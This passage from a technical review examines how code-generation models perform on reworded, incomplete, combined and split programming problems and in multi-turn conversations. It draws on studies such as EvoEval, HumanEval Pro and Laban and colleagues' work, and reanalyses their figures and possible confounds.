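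Xia and colleagues see the losses, which were larger among instruction-tuned models, as a possible sign of memorisation. That is plausible, but an unusual requirement can also make a problem harder. A tester can distinguish these explanations by running each failed program on the original problem's tests. If the program passes, the model has written the old program despite the new text. If it fails them too, ordinary difficulty is a more likely explanation.

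A faithful rewording of the seed is another useful control. If a model solves the seed and its rewording but repeatedly fails the version with the changed requirement, unfamiliar wording is probably not the cause.

Turbulence, a 2023 benchmark, extends the idea by testing instruction-tuned models on families of near-identical questions. A family gives more information than a single pair. If a model reliably solves nine versions of a question and reliably fails the tenth, it can probably apply the general method, and the tester can look for what makes the tenth different.

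### Vague, contradictory and incomplete descriptions

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, used GPT-4 to make the problem descriptions in HumanEval and MBPP ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, and left the tests unchanged. An ambiguous description can be read in more than one way, a contradictory one contains incompatible requirements, and an incomplete one omits something essential. Five researchers reviewed the whole set, found the intended flaw in 93% of the descriptions, and had the unsuitable ones corrected by hand.

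One MBPP problem is to compute the volume of a triangular prism. When the word "triangular" was missing, a model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input. The function fails the tests, but it is a sensible way to compute the volume of a prism of unknown shape. When the description called the prism a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", a model computed only the area of a triangle. That is a worse mistake, although few people would describe a prism this way.

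The table shows how many percentage points of pass@1 the seven models lost.

| Description | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 12.8 to 28.7 | 12.3 to 28.2 |
| Ambiguous | 13.4 to 39.0 | 11.6 to 23.0 |
| Contradictory | 33.5 to 77.5 | 17.1 to 35.6 |

Larbi and colleagues summarise the losses as 20 to 40 points, but the full range is much wider. The largest losses are also the hardest to interpret. GPT-4 fell from 73.8% to 6.7% on contradictory HumanEval problems, but when a description contains two incompatible requirements, a model can satisfy one and fail because the tests check the other. It would be better for the model to point out the contradiction, but it gets no credit for that when the tests only run code.

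Larbi and colleagues separately tested whether the models could recognise a bad description by asking them to classify 300 clear and 300 damaged ones. The best score was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and some models did slightly worse than chance. These results are better evidence of a weakness than the coding scores, because each description has a correct classification.

Akli and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ten models, including the more recent GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. They tested missing requirements, vague words and typing errors separately. On HumanEval, removing one requirement lowered the models' scores by between 7.9 and 15.3 points. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost 9.7 points from a starting score of about 96%, so being a stronger model helped little when information was missing. Typing and formatting errors never lowered a score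 by more than 3.7 points, and a few models did slightly better with them.

Rewording HumanEval problems in vaguer terms lowered scores by 1.3 to 12.2 points, but some of the reworded problems also renamed the function, in one case from `intersperse` to `place_between`. The tests did not change, so a correct program would fail unless the grader allowed for the new name. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lost only 1.3 points, which suggests that this problem was not widespread.

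The same changes had much less effect on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Most scores moved by less than two points, although GPT-5-mini's fell by 4.0 points when a requirement was missing. Akli and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the sample inputs and outputs, which often imply the missing rule. This makes sense, but some models' scores were also too low to fall much. CodeLlama-7B, for example, solved only 8.1% of the original problems.

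Problem descriptions can be incomplete even before anyone alters them for a test. Akli and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect flawed descriptions, and it flagged 33 of 197 original MBPP descriptions. Three researchers examined the 33 and agreed that 24 were incomplete. Such problems are unsuitable for a rewording test, because a model may have solved the original only by a lucky guess or from memory.

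### System prompts and rewriting rules

Developers often put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the problem description. Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, compared five system prompts on 230 Java and 230 Python problems. The shortest was just a request for an executable method, and the longer ones added rules such as handling invalid inputs and covering edge cases.

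For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, changing the system prompt made no significant difference when the prompt contained no worked examples. In Java, adding three fixed examples cut its score under the shortest system prompt from 39.6% to 14.4%. With the same examples and the longest system prompt, it scored 29.6%. In Python, the system prompts made no significant difference with or without examples. These results show that examples meant to help can do more harm than most paraphrases, and that a result in one programming language may not hold in another. They are not a pure test of rewording, because the longer prompts also add instructions.

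If wording can cause failures, better wording should prevent some of them. Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026), in *From Failing to Passing*, searched for rewriting rules that turn failures into passes:

1. The search starts with six handwritten rules. Each names a pattern in the text, an edit to make and any exceptions.
2. GPT-4o-mini applies the rules to a set of problems, and the code model tries to solve the rewritten versions.
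3. GPT-5-mini revises the rules after seeing which problems improved and which got worse. The search also deletes rules at random and merges successful sets.
4. A new set normally survives only if it solves more problems than the set it came from. After ten rounds, the researchers choose the best set using problems that the search has not seen.

The rules may clarify or rearrange information but not add any. A typical one replaces mathematical symbols with plain English, so that "1 ≤ N" becomes "N is at least 1". One problem was to add up the numbers formed by every run of consecutive digits in a string. Codestral-22B failed when the goal appeared only as a formula, and three rounds of feedback from failed tests did not help. It passed after the rewrite stated the goal in words.

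On 300 test problems each from LiveCodeBench and APPS, another programming benchmark, the rules alone fixed between 8% and 22% of the failures of two open models. Rules developed for Codestral fixed 36% of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures on LiveCodeBench and 28% on APPS. Apparently, the original wording had kept these models from solving some problems they were able to solve. Rewording can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, and a low score on the seeds can partly reflect their wording.

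However, the researchers rewrote only problems that the model had failed. Any rewrite gives a model another chance at a borderline problem, and a neutral one should break about as many solutions as it fixes. Luck alone is unlikely to explain Codestral's results on APPS, where the rules fixed 35 failures, because a neutral rewrite would then have to break about 35 of the 47 problems the model had solved. Luck is a more plausible explanation for Claude Haiku 4.5 on LiveCodeBench, where breaking 26 of the 228 solved problems, or 11%, would cancel out the 26 fixes. Applying the rules to the solved problems too, and comparing the results with those of ordinary paraphrases, would show whether the rules themselves help.

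Even if the gains are real, the rules don't explain most failures. For the two open models, 67% to 83% of failures remained after every repair method the researchers tried, including feedback from failed tests. GPT-4o-mini's clarifications may also have contributed some understanding that the code model lacked. Rewriting is most useful when the user has tests, because the user can keep the original answer if it passes and try a rewrite only if it fails.

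### Recent models and coding agents

Few studies appear to have tested the strongest current models on faithfully reworded problems. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, November 2026) still uses Gemini-pro, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon 7B, which are all several generations old. Its method is more useful than its ranking of these models. The researchers generate variants of a task, sort them by distance from the original text, and run them in that order until the model fails. They record the distance of the first failure and of the last success before it, then average both over all tasks.

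Testing reworded variants until the model fails measures how much rewording it can tolerate, which a simple pass rate does not. The models tolerated less on complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading. But stopping at the first failure makes the method sensitive to chance, because a model that randomly fails one attempt in ten will soon fail on some variant, however small the changes.

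The closest thing to a current rewording test is *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026), which tests coding agents. It started with 381 software tasks based on real GitHub issues. The researchers compared such issues with real requests to coding agents and found that 88% of the requests contained little more than a statement of the problem, while only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that sparse. They then varied the style and information in each task but kept the required fix the same.

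Four models from the DeepSeek V4 and MiMo V2.5 families attempted tasks that had been reworded in a casual style without losing any information. On average, their success rate did not change for bug fixes and fell by 1.8 percentage points for feature requests. None of the eight comparisons showed a statistically significant change. This is encouraging, but with about 190 tasks of each type, the test could easily miss a loss of two or three points.

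Removing the description of the desired behaviour from bug reports had a larger effect. The success rate fell by 8.0 points on average, and the drop was significant for all four models. Leaving out the steps to reproduce the bug and details of the software environment had no consistent effect. Someone using an agent therefore gains more from stating what the program should do than from polishing the prose.

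Kim and colleagues did not test the leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tested strong models and found that the share of tasks solved was 4.0 points lower for GPT 5.5 and 6.7 points lower for Opus 4.8 with a nitpicking simulated user than with a neutral one. However, these conversations ran over several messages, so wording was not the only difference.

An agent also reads the code it has to change. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports that agents are sensitive to how that code is structured, even when its behaviour stays the same. Models can also rank differently on robustness when they run inside a different agent. A tester should therefore use the agent that people will work with, and vary the surrounding code as well as the request.

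## Testing with two problems combined into one

A combined problem requires a new program, unlike a reworded one. If a model solves both parts separately but fails the combined problem, it may have trouble combining solutions, or the combined problem may require something that neither part did. Most published tests don't distinguish between these two causes.

### An early result with chained operations

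The OpenAI researchers who introduced Codex in 2021 tested it on chains of simple string operations. They wrote 13 operations, such as converting a string to lowercase or reversing the order of its words, each with a one-line description and a line of Python. They joined the descriptions to make a docstring and the lines of code to make the reference solution. Each added operation cut the pass rate of the 12-billion-parameter Codex by a factor of roughly two to three. They argued that a human programmer who can handle a chain of two operations should be able to handle a chain of any length.

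Accuracy could fall steeply even if combining operations made none of them harder, because the independence baseline, p^N, also shrinks by a constant factor with each added part. Under this baseline, accuracy falls by a factor of two to three per added part for a model that gets a single operation right between a third and half of the time. Combining made the operations harder only if Codex got single ones right more often than that.

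Some of the descriptions were also ambiguous. Removing "every third character" would normally mean the third, sixth and ninth, but the reference code removes the first, fourth and seventh. Removing "the first and last two characters" could mean three characters or four. A longer chain is more likely to include an ambiguous description, so even an excellent programmer's score would fall as the chains got longer.

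In another failure, Codex had to add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of w, x, y and z. It changed x and y correctly but left w unchanged and returned only z times w.

### Blending two problems or chaining them

EvoEval has two sets of combined problems. In the first, COMBINE, GPT-4 blended the ideas of two seed problems. Xia and colleagues told it not to simply return the two answers side by side, so the combined problems were almost certain to involve some new logic.

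One COMBINE problem merges two tasks, using a table to convert grade averages to letter grades and checking whether two strings contain the same characters. The function returns the letter grades only if the student's name and the course title have the same characters. The combination is rather contrived, and the function receives a list of grade averages but only one name.

GPT-4 failed this problem. Its program compares the sorted letters of the two strings, so it rejects "aaabcd" and "dddcba", which the docstring gives as a match. Xia and colleagues point out this mistake, but the program also gets the grade boundaries wrong. The table requires more than 3.0 for a B+, but the program gives a B+ at exactly 3.0. It makes the same mistake at other boundaries, so three of the five grades in the docstring's example are wrong. Both mistakes are in rules taken from the seed problems, not in the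 logic that combines them.

The second set, COMBINE-NAIVE, is meant to add no logic at all. It chains two problems, A and B, so that the correct program computes B(A(x)). In one example, A adds two numbers, and B multiplies the odd digits of a number, or returns 0 if all its digits are even. The combined description is to do the first and then apply the second to the result:

```python
def add_digits(x, y):
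    n = x + y
    product, found = 1, False
    for d in str(n):
        if int(d) % 2 == 1:
            product *= int(d)
            found = True
    return product if found else 0
```

For 17 and 18, the sum is 35 and the answer is 3 × 5 = 15. For 20 and 4, the sum is 24, which has no odd digits, so the answer is 0. A program that did the steps in the wrong order would get 7 from 17 and 1 from 18, and return 8.

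The table gives the composition percentages for both sets, counting only combinations where the model had solved both seeds. The last column gives the share of all 1,074 COMBINE-NAIVE problems that the model solved.

| Model | COMBINE | COMBINE-NAIVE | All of COMBINE-NAIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50 of 93 (53.8%) | 766 of 1,018 (75.2%) | 72.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 38 of 79 (48.1%) | 407 of 863 (47.2%) | 43.9% |
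| Claude 3 | 35 of 81 (43.2%) | 359 of 796 (45.1%) | 42.5% |
| Gemini | 19 of 46 (41.3%) | 225 of 364 (61.8%) | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 29 of 71 (40.8%) | 462 of 740 (62.4%) | 52.3% |
| ChatGPT | 24 of 65 (36.9%) | 474 of 799 (59.3%) | 51.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 19 of 63 (30.2%) | 286 of 592 (48.3%) | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.5 7B | 18 of 62 (29.0%) | 393 of 634 (62.0%) | 50.3% |

The COMBINE figures are based on few problems. The 95% Wilson interval for GPT-4 is 44% to 64%, so its lead over GPT-4 Turbo could easily be due to chance. Still, every model failed a large share of combinations whose parts it had solved, and having to solve the parts again is unlikely to explain losses of this size.

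### Why a 7B model beat GPT-4 Turbo

COMBINE-NAIVE should be the easier set because it adds no new ideas. Six of the eight models have a composition percentage 18 to 33 points higher on it than on COMBINE, but GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 hardly improve. As a result, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters scores 62.0% on COMBINE-NAIVE and GPT-4 Turbo only 47.2%, although GPT-4 Turbo is well ahead on COMBINE and solves more of the seeds.

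Part of the gap exists because the small model's percentage covers fewer combinations, which were probably easier on average. On all 1,074 combinations, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 6. But the small model is still ahead, which is hard to explain by programming ability.

The form of the answer is a more likely explanation. The description contains two original docstrings under a single function header. A model might write two separate functions, return both results, or split its answer into several pieces of code. Whether such an answer passes depends on how the grader extracts the program. Xia and colleagues ask instruction-tuned models to put their code in a code block, and a script removes the block's markers before the tests run. *CRPE* (2025), which trains a model to reason about code, evaluates only the last code snippet in each answer. If a model put each half of a combined problem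 in its own snippet, that rule would exclude the first half from evaluation.

A careful program may also fail because of how the problems were combined. Xia and colleagues matched A's output to B's input by type, such as integer, but not by range. In the example above, the sum of two integers can be negative, but the second half is defined only for positive numbers. The program shown here would crash on a negative sum because it tries to convert the minus sign to a digit. Another program might deliberately raise an error or ignore the sign. A tester should remove such inputs or specify what the function should return for them.

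Neither explanation is certain, but reading a few dozen of GPT-4 Turbo's failures would probably show which is right. If the code computes the right thing in the wrong form, the low score is weak evidence about the model's ability to combine solutions.

Gemini solved 467 of the COMBINE-NAIVE problems, even though it had failed at least one seed for 242 of them and both seeds for 37. The combined problems may not have triggered the edge cases that Gemini got wrong in the seeds, or the new wording may have helped. Either way, testing the reworded seed descriptions separately would give a better measure of performance on the parts than the original HumanEval results do.

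### Solving a problem and then using the solution

HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro make the connection between the two problems explicit. Yu and colleagues tell the model to solve the harder problem by calling its solution to the base problem, or seed. They named this task self-invoking code generation. In one pair, the first function replaces one character in a string with another, and the second makes several such replacements. For example, replacing p with b and y with i turns "python" into "bithon". The obvious way to write the second function is to call the first once per replacement.

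Even this small step adds a complication that the base problem doesn't have. Suppose the function must replace a with b and b with a. Two successive calls turn "ab" into "bb" and then into "aa", whereas replacing both letters at the same time gives "ba". A model could therefore solve the base problem and still get the second one wrong.

The table shows pass@1 scores for some of the strongest models that Yu and colleagues tested in 2024. The columns marked "+ example" give the scores when the prompt included one worked example.

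| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval Pro | + example | MBPP | MBPP Pro | + example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 97.6 | 76.2 | 84.8 | 93.9 | 68.3 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-instruct | 92.7 | 70.1 | 80.5 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 77.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.1 | 72.6 | 79.9 | 91.0 | 66.4 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 75.0 | 77.4 | 86.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.2 | 72.0 | 76.2 | 85.7 | 69.3 | 73.3 |
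| DeepseekCoder-V2-instruct | 90.2 | 77.4 | 82.3 | 89.4 | 71.4 | 76.5 |

Yu and colleagues put the typical drop at 10 to 15 percentage points, but without the example these six models lost 13 to 26. Models would be expected to lose some points even if they failed on each function independently. If the second function were as hard as a typical HumanEval problem, GPT-4o would score about 0.902 × 0.902, or 81%. It scored 75%, so independent failures would account for nine of the 15 points it lost. The same calculation gives 95% for o1-mini, which leaves 19 of its 21 lost points unexplained.

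Contamination could explain some of the rest, since a model that got part of its HumanEval score by memorizing solutions would do worse on any newly written problem, combined or not.

### What goes wrong in the programs

Most of the failed programs run without crashing but return a wrong result, including 116 of o1-mini's 159 failures on the two sets. Another 23 of o1-mini's failures come from an undefined name, such as a misnamed function, compared with 39 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 172. Crashes caused by wrong types, wrong values or positions beyond the end of a list are less common.

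The error type doesn't always show what the model misunderstood. In one problem, the base function finds the "strongest" name in a list by comparing the number of capital and small letters, and the second function does this for several lists. o1-mini wrote a function that takes a list of pairs, but the tests supply a dictionary, so the program crashed. Yu and colleagues classify this as an error in a variable's value. It looks more like a mismatch in input format, as with the dictionary of cones in MBPP Pro.

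A wrong result can be just as hard to interpret. One base problem is to find the largest number smaller than n that divides n, so the answer for 15 is 5. The harder problem is to find the largest common divisor of a list. The program written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-base returned 5 for the list 15, 30 and 45, but the tests require 15. The program carried over the base problem's rule that a number does not count as its own divisor. But the description accompanying the program also states this rule, even though its example gives 15 as the answer.

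That program never calls its first function, and doing so would not have helped much. The tests only check what the second function returns, so a model can pass a self-invoking problem without calling the first function. A test of reuse would also need to check whether the program calls it, for instance by replacing the first function with one that records when it runs.

### Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples

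Yu and colleagues also tried adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. GPT-4o's score on HumanEval Pro rose from 75.0% to 78.0%, which they call a significant improvement. It failed 36 problems instead of 41. Failures from wrong results fell from 28 to 24, and those from undefined names fell from 10 to 9. Even if the added prompt fixed five problems and broke none, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-instruct gained more, 5.4 points, but none of the four models they tested gained more than 0.3 points on MBPP Pro.

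One worked example helped more. It raised o1-mini's score from 76.2% to 84.8% on HumanEval Pro and from 68.3% to 81.2% on MBPP Pro. All six models in the table improved on both sets, but OpenCoder-8B-instruct, which is not in the table, fell from 59.1% to 54.9% on HumanEval Pro.

The example may help by showing the model what kind of answer to give, such as two complete functions in one file. But fixing undefined names can't account for all of o1-mini's gain. On MBPP Pro, the example raised the number of problems it solved by 49. Only 31 of its original failures were crashes of any kind, including 15 undefined names. So for at least 18 of the newly solved problems, the original program must have run and returned a wrong result. On HumanEval Pro, that minimum is only two.

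The example may therefore have helped o1-mini reuse its first solution correctly, or it may have clarified what the tests expected. Either way, the score without an example understates what the model can do. A tester should report scores with and without an example, and choose the example from outside the test set so that it doesn't reveal an answer.

### How much of the drop comes from combining

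In the 2025 version of their paper, Yu and colleagues find that the reference solutions to most self-invoking problems have more lines of code than those to their base problems. Models also pass less often when the solution is longer. The base problems alone are therefore not a fair comparison, though these findings don't show how much of the drop is due to length.

The drop also depends on which model writes the problems. Yu and colleagues made a second version of HumanEval Pro with GPT-4o instead of DeepSeek-V2.5. GPT-4o scored about the same on both, 73.8% on its own problems and 75.0% on DeepSeek's, so it gained no obvious advantage from writing them. But Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-instruct scored 76.8% on GPT-4o's problems and 70.1% on DeepSeek's. Switching to GPT-4o's problems therefore cuts its loss relative to HumanEval from 23 points to 16 and puts it ahead of GPT-4o. Across nine models the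 two sets of scores correlate at 0.955, which supports the broad ranking but not differences of a few points.

Some problems do not give the model enough information. In one example, Yu and colleagues ask for a function that feeds a group of rabbits from a limited stock of carrots. Each rabbit has already eaten some carrots and needs a certain number more. The function should return the total number eaten by all the rabbits and the number left. In one test, three rabbits have eaten 5, 4 and 1 carrots and need 6, 8 and 10 more, with 25 in stock. The expected answer is 24 eaten and 1 left. However, the total is 34 if it includes the carrots eaten earlier, as the base function's total does. A model that reused its own base function and returned 34 would fail, even though its reading of the description was reasonable.

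Yu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-instruct solved 69.2% of HumanEval Pro with one sampled answer per problem and 73.3% with ten. It failed all ten attempts on more than a quarter of the problems, so bad luck alone doesn't explain the failures. The cause could be a consistent weakness in the model or a consistent fault in the problems. However, the sampling temperature was only 0.2, so the ten answers may have been much alike.

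BigCodeBench-Lite Pro applies the same method to problems that use many software libraries. Yu and colleagues chose 57 problems with solve rates between 50% and 70% and wrote a harder counterpart for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 73.7% to 50.9%, and DeepSeek-V2.5 from 80.7% to 50.9%. GPT-4o fell only from 64.9% to 52.6%, which is above the 42% obtained by squaring its base score. This may well be because the two problems in a pair cover the same topic, so their difficulties are correlated. With only 57 problems, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's score on the harder set runs from 40% to 65%.

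One of these problems is to divide a set of points into three groups and draw a Voronoi diagram of each group. A Voronoi diagram splits the plane into regions according to which point is nearest. GPT-4o's program crashed when given three points, because each group then had a single point and the library routine needs more. Calling the base function would not have helped, since it uses the same routine.

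Supplying a working base function, the control described earlier, would show how much of the drop is due to the new logic. Let a be the share of base problems the model solves alone, and b the share of harder problems it solves when the prompt contains a correct base function. If combining causes no extra difficulty, then

expected score = a × b

Suppose a is 97% and b is 80%. The expected score is then about 78%, so a model that scores 76% has lost almost nothing by having to write both functions. If b were 95%, the expected score would be about 92%, and a score of 76% would suggest that the model has serious difficulty writing both functions together.

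EvoEval's TOOL_USE set gives some idea of what b might be. Its problems come with working helper functions, which raised the average score by a relative 81.3% over the same problems without them. Yet Xia and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved only 68% of the problems and Claude 3 only 69%. The problems differ from those in HumanEval Pro, but they show that models can still often fail when given correct parts.

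### Results from 2026

The models above are now old, and there appear to be no published scores on these sets for the strongest closed models of late 2026. The most useful recent results are for open models. In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before the answer. They explicitly asked for both functions in one self-contained block of code, which leaves less room for confusion about the format.

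One model, Qwen3-32B, could run with its reasoning switched on or off. Over five runs, reasoning raised its average score on HumanEval Pro from 71.1% to 76.5%, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 8.5 points for the gain. On MBPP Pro, the average rose from 68.1% to 69.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model typically wrote more than 2,000 tokens of reasoning per MBPP Pro problem.

The four reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested scored between 76.0% and 77.1% on HumanEval Pro, close to o1-mini's 76.2% in 2024. On MBPP Pro they scored between 65.7% and 69.5%. The largest had 70 billion parameters, and all were compressed to 4-bit precision to save memory, which may have lowered their scores, so they are a poor guide to how current frontier models would perform. Huang and colleagues did not run the original HumanEval and MBPP problems, so their results can't show whether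 the models do worse on combined problems than on single ones.

The similar scores might reflect a shared weakness, but faulty problems could produce the same pattern. Huang and colleagues found and removed four MBPP Pro problems whose reference solutions fail their own tests, but that check would miss problems like the one about rabbits. Still, o1-mini solved 85% of HumanEval Pro and 81% of MBPP Pro when given a worked example, so faulty problems do not make scores above 77% or 70% impossible.

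Longer reasoning did not get the models past this level. Huang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, with its own reasoning switched off, write programs from only the first half of the stored reasoning. Its scores were usually slightly lower than with the full reasoning, but no difference was statistically significant. In one case, the original model had written 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a correct 12-line program, and the reasoning already contained the complete function. Longer reasoning can fix a logic mistake but cannot recover a requirement missing from the description. Comparing which problems the four models fail would help separate these two causes of failure, and a person could then read the problems that all four fail.

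## Testing with problems split into parts

EvoEval's set of split problems is called DECOMPOSE. To build it, Xia and colleagues selected 50 HumanEval problems and had GPT-4 break each into two smaller problems, with the same checks as for the other EvoEval sets. Models attempt each of the 100 parts separately.

The decomposition percentage is the share of solved seeds for which a model also solves both parts. The recomposition percentage is the share of failed seeds for which the model solves both parts. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published counts, show how often the models solved single parts.

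| Model | Decomposition | Recomposition | Single parts of solved seeds | Single parts of failed seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37 of 47 (78.7%) | 0 of 3 (0%) | 84 of 94 (89%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29 of 39 (74.4%) | 4 of 11 (36.4%) | 67 of 78 (86%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Gemini | 13 of 19 (68.4%) | 10 of 31 (32.3%) | 32 of 38 (84%) | 38 of 62 (61%) |
| Claude 3 | 26 of 39 (66.7%) | 6 of 11 (54.5%) | 63 of 78 (81%) | 17 of 22 (77%) |
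| DeepSeek Coder 1.5 7B | 18 of 27 (66.7%) | 9 of 23 (39.1%) | 44 of 54 (81%) | 29 of 46 (63%) |
| ChatGPT | 19 of 33 (57.6%) | 11 of 17 (64.7%) | 51 of 66 (77%) | 26 of 34 (76%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16 of 28 (57.1%) | 11 of 22 (50.0%) | 42 of 56 (75%) | 33 of 44 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 18 of 33 (54.5%) | 8 of 17 (47.1%) | 50 of 66 (76%) | 25 of 34 (74%) |

### Why models fail parts of solved problems

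The decomposition percentages are low largely because both parts have to pass, so they give less support than they seem to for Xia and colleagues' suggestion that models recall whole solutions. GPT-4 solved 89% of the parts of the seeds it had solved. If it failed parts independently, it would solve both parts of about 80% of these seeds (0.89 × 0.89), close to the actual 78.7%. The same calculation comes within three points of the reported figure for all eight models. The percentages are also imprecise, with a 95% interval for GPT-4 of 65% to 88%.

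The models still failed between 11% and 25% of the single parts from seeds they had solved. For ChatGPT, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek Coder 33B, the success rate on parts was almost the same whether or not the model had solved the seed. Memorisation of the seeds would explain this, because recalling a solution is little evidence of skill. But models would also fail a badly written part whether or not they had solved its seed. For GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini, the success rate was more than 20 percentage points higher on parts of solved seeds than on parts of unsolved ones.

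GPT-4 has the strangest result, since it solved 94% of the 50 seeds but only 87% of the parts, which it wrote itself and which were supposed to be easier. The choice of seeds may explain some of this. GPT-4 solved only 82.3% of HumanEval as a whole, while the other seven models all did better on HumanEval than on the seeds. The seeds therefore seem to favour GPT-4, and its score would probably have fallen somewhat on any new problems.

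A part can also require more than the seed did. One HumanEval problem is to find the nth number that is both prime and in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it. Suppose one part is to check whether a number is prime. A program for the seed can start its search at 2, so its prime check never receives 0 or 1. A check that wrongly counts 1 as prime would work inside that program but fail when tested alone, which would reveal a bug but not memorisation.

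A tester can find out which explanation applies by taking the code for the part from the model's solution to the seed and running it on the part's tests. If it passes, the model wrote working code for the seed but couldn't reproduce it from the new description, which is good evidence of brittleness. If it fails, the part requires something that the seed's tests did not check. Joining the reference solutions for the two parts and running them on the seed's tests also helps confirm that the parts together make up the seed problem.

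### Supplying a part ready-made

A tester can supply one part of a problem and see whether the model solves the rest. EvoEval's TOOL_USE set does this by providing helper functions, although the main problem's description does not mention them and the model may ignore them. The helpers raised the average score from 28.6% to about 52%, a relative gain of 81.3%, and instruction-tuned models gained less than base models.

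Much of the difficulty therefore lies in the parts, though some of the gain may come from extra information in the helpers. In one problem, the function has to count how often each vowel occurs, and the helper `check_vowel` tests whether a letter is a vowel. This helper saves only a line or so of code, but it specifies which letters count as vowels. Giving the model the helper's description without its code would show how much of the gain comes from this information.

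### One request spread over several messages

Users often split a problem unintentionally by explaining it a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated such conversations for six kinds of task, including Python programming. GPT-4o proposed how to divide each request into short pieces, and the researchers reviewed the divisions. The first piece states the general aim, and each later piece adds one detail. For the vowel problem, a user might ask for a function that counts the vowels in a word, then mention that y counts only at the end, and then that capitals count too.

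These pieces are parts of one problem's description, unlike the pieces in DECOMPOSE, which are small problems with their own solutions. The model doesn't have the full description until the last message, so before then, asking a question may be better than writing a program.

The simulation works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It starts with the general aim and then reveals at most one further piece per message, choosing and phrasing it to suit the conversation.
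2. The model under test replies as it likes. It does not know that more details are coming.
3. If the reply contains a complete program, the grader runs the tests.
4. The conversation ends when a program passes or the user has no more pieces to reveal.

As a control, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. If a model does well on the original request and on this list but badly in conversation, the conversation is the likely cause. The code set has 100 problems. *SeDT* (2026) lists 45 from HumanEval and 55 of medium difficulty from LiveCodeBench. The table shows average pass rates on these problems over ten runs each.

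| Model | Original request | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 97.1% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 82.9% | 61.3% |
| o3 | 86.4% | 87.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0% | 76.2% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 52.7% | 51.6% |

All 15 models in the study did worse on code when the request was split across a conversation, with an average relative loss of 29%. This happened even though a model could submit several programs during the conversation and needed only one to pass.

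In the control, where the models got all the pieces in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance across all six tasks but only 89% on code. Over a third of the average loss on code was therefore already present in the control. Llama 3.3 70B lost 19 points in the control and only one more in conversation, so the cause was apparently the wording or layout of the pieces, or some detail lost when the problem was split. For o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly all the loss came from the conversation.

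Repeating the information recovers part of the loss. Laban and colleagues added a final message that restated every piece. This raised GPT-4o's average score across code and three other tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, compared with 90.9% when it got the same pieces in a single message. The model had all the information by the end in both cases, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier conversation. Restating everything so far in each message helped less, raising the score to 65.3%. A user whose conversation has gone wrong is therefore better off putting all the requirements into one message in a new conversation.

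Laban and colleagues found that models tend to offer a complete program too early, fill the gaps with guesses, and then build on that program even after a new message contradicts it. Longer answers contain more guesses, which may be why the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others. Splitting requests into fewer pieces didn't help much. In a test with 31 requests, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became less reliable even when each request came in only two pieces.

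The researchers attribute most of the loss to unreliability, which they define as the gap between a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores over repeated runs of one task. On average, unreliability more than doubled in conversation, while the 90th percentile score fell by only 16%. The measure is crude for pass-or-fail tasks such as code, because it can jump from 0 to 100 when a model goes from ten successes in ten runs to eight. It is still useful to know that the models often solved a problem in some conversations but not in others.

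### Newer models in conversation

Laban's team has since repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onwards. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss over the six tasks shrank only from 39% to 33%. Results improved most on Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. In the original study, the average loss on Python was 29%, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 16%.

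*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) also found that models did much worse on divided requests than on full ones, on code and three other tasks. It proposes rewriting the conversation as one explicit, self-contained instruction before the model answers, which automates the step of starting again with a complete request, as users are advised to do.

Training may also help. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training models on their own answers to complete requests largely closed the gap. However, Llama 3.2 3B's score on complete requests fell after training, which narrows the gap without making the model better in conversation. Testers should therefore report both scores, not just their ratio.

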